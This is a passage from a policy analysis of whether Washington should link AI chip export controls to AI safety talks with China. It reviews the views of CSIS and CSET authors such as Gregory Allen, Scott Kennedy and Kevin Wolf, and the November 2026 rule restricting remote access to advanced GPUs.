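Rivals may also care about who gains more. In the package where relief does Washington little harm, Washington gains 1 and Beijing gains 6. An American official who thinks mainly about the technology race could reject it even though both countries would be better off. That official would have support in Congress. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, says the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole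 China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### What CSIS and CSET authors have said

Allen is the most important case at CSIS because he favored safety talks with China's military and also shaped the debate on chips. His 2022 CSIS paper, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, analyzed the first broad chip controls and described one of their aims as "strangling" China's AI and supercomputing industries. According to a biography from SEMICON Taiwan, an industry conference, The Economist placed his chip reports "very much at the center" of US policymaking.

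Allen's 2022 analysis also explained that the controls covered all of China, not just its armed forces, because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties commercial AI so closely to the military that Washington cannot restrict one without the other. On this view, a safety deal that gave chips only to civilian companies would still help the Chinese military.

In his December 2025 Senate testimony, he called the denial of advanced chips and chipmaking tools Washington's most significant move in the AI race. Without the chip controls, he said, China might well have built the first data center with a million AI chips. He also argued that no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to stop pursuing technological independence. He compared chips to nuclear submarines, which China would gladly buy from the United States and then copy as fast as it could. He advised making China's goals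 as expensive and complicated as possible to reach.

Allen's written testimony does not discuss safety talks, though he mentions having taken part in government conversations with China's military about AI. His arguments strongly suggest that he would not trade chips for safety. If he is right, the United States would give up a great deal by easing chip controls and would not change Beijing's plans. But he does not clearly support McGuire's view of leverage either. McGuire expects pressure to change what Beijing wants, while Allen told the senators to worry less about changing China's goals. The two positions are compatible only if Beijing can remain set on making its own chips and still become more willing to accept limits on AI. Allen has since left CSIS to run his own research firm.

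Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of CSIS discussed chips and AI dangers together after the May 2026 summit. They explained that chip limits make it harder for China to train the best models independently. But distilling American models gives Beijing another way to narrow the gap, which weakens chips as leverage. They noted that China had reportedly received none of the H200 chips that Trump was willing to let Nvidia sell, because the Communist Party restricted the purchases. They did not suggest trading chip controls for safety promises.

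Scott Kennedy of CSIS came closer to treating AI safety and chip controls as parts of one bargain. In CSIS's *What did the Trump-Xi Summit Achieve?* (2026), a discussion recorded as Trump flew home from Beijing, he listed an AI safety protocol and no new chip controls among the likely results, along with aircraft orders and tariff limits. He called the overall outcome "a grand bargain for China" and thought China had given up very little. Kennedy was judging the economic results, and he did not say that either government had made concessions on chips in exchange for the safety protocol. He also thought the protocol mostly extended an agreement from the Biden years.

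CSET does not appear to have published a study of whether Washington should link chip controls to safety talks. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania did not make talks conditional on trade in 2019, but they wrote before the broad chip controls existed. In testimony on CSET's website, Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, argued that allies will adopt similar controls only if they believe doing so serves their own security. He was not addressing linkage, but his argument is relevant to it. If Washington traded the controls for Chinese promises, the Dutch and Japanese governments might wonder why they had given up sales in the name of security.

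### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A new American rule soon tested how well AI safety could be negotiated separately from chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries, which let them use American chips without importing them. The rule requires suppliers to get a license before providing advanced chips to a data center that they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H200 chips. Exporters also need licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

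The timing was almost exactly what Xiao had advised against. The administration released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported, and it took effect on November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed an earlier chip restriction, which was much narrower than the new rule, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

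In its announcement, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore restricting China's computing power while he led the AI dialogue with Beijing. A Chinese official could easily see the rule and the dialogue as parts of one strategy, even if Bessent wanted the dialogue for its own sake.

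CSIS responded within days with Kevin Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026), which discussed what the rule meant for industry and for competition with China.

The rule did not stop the presidents from meeting or discussing AI, which is good evidence that their talks can survive a new chip restriction. It is weaker evidence that the working-level dialogue can, since its November round may not have taken place. The dispute may also get worse. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts that Washington will end up between the two.
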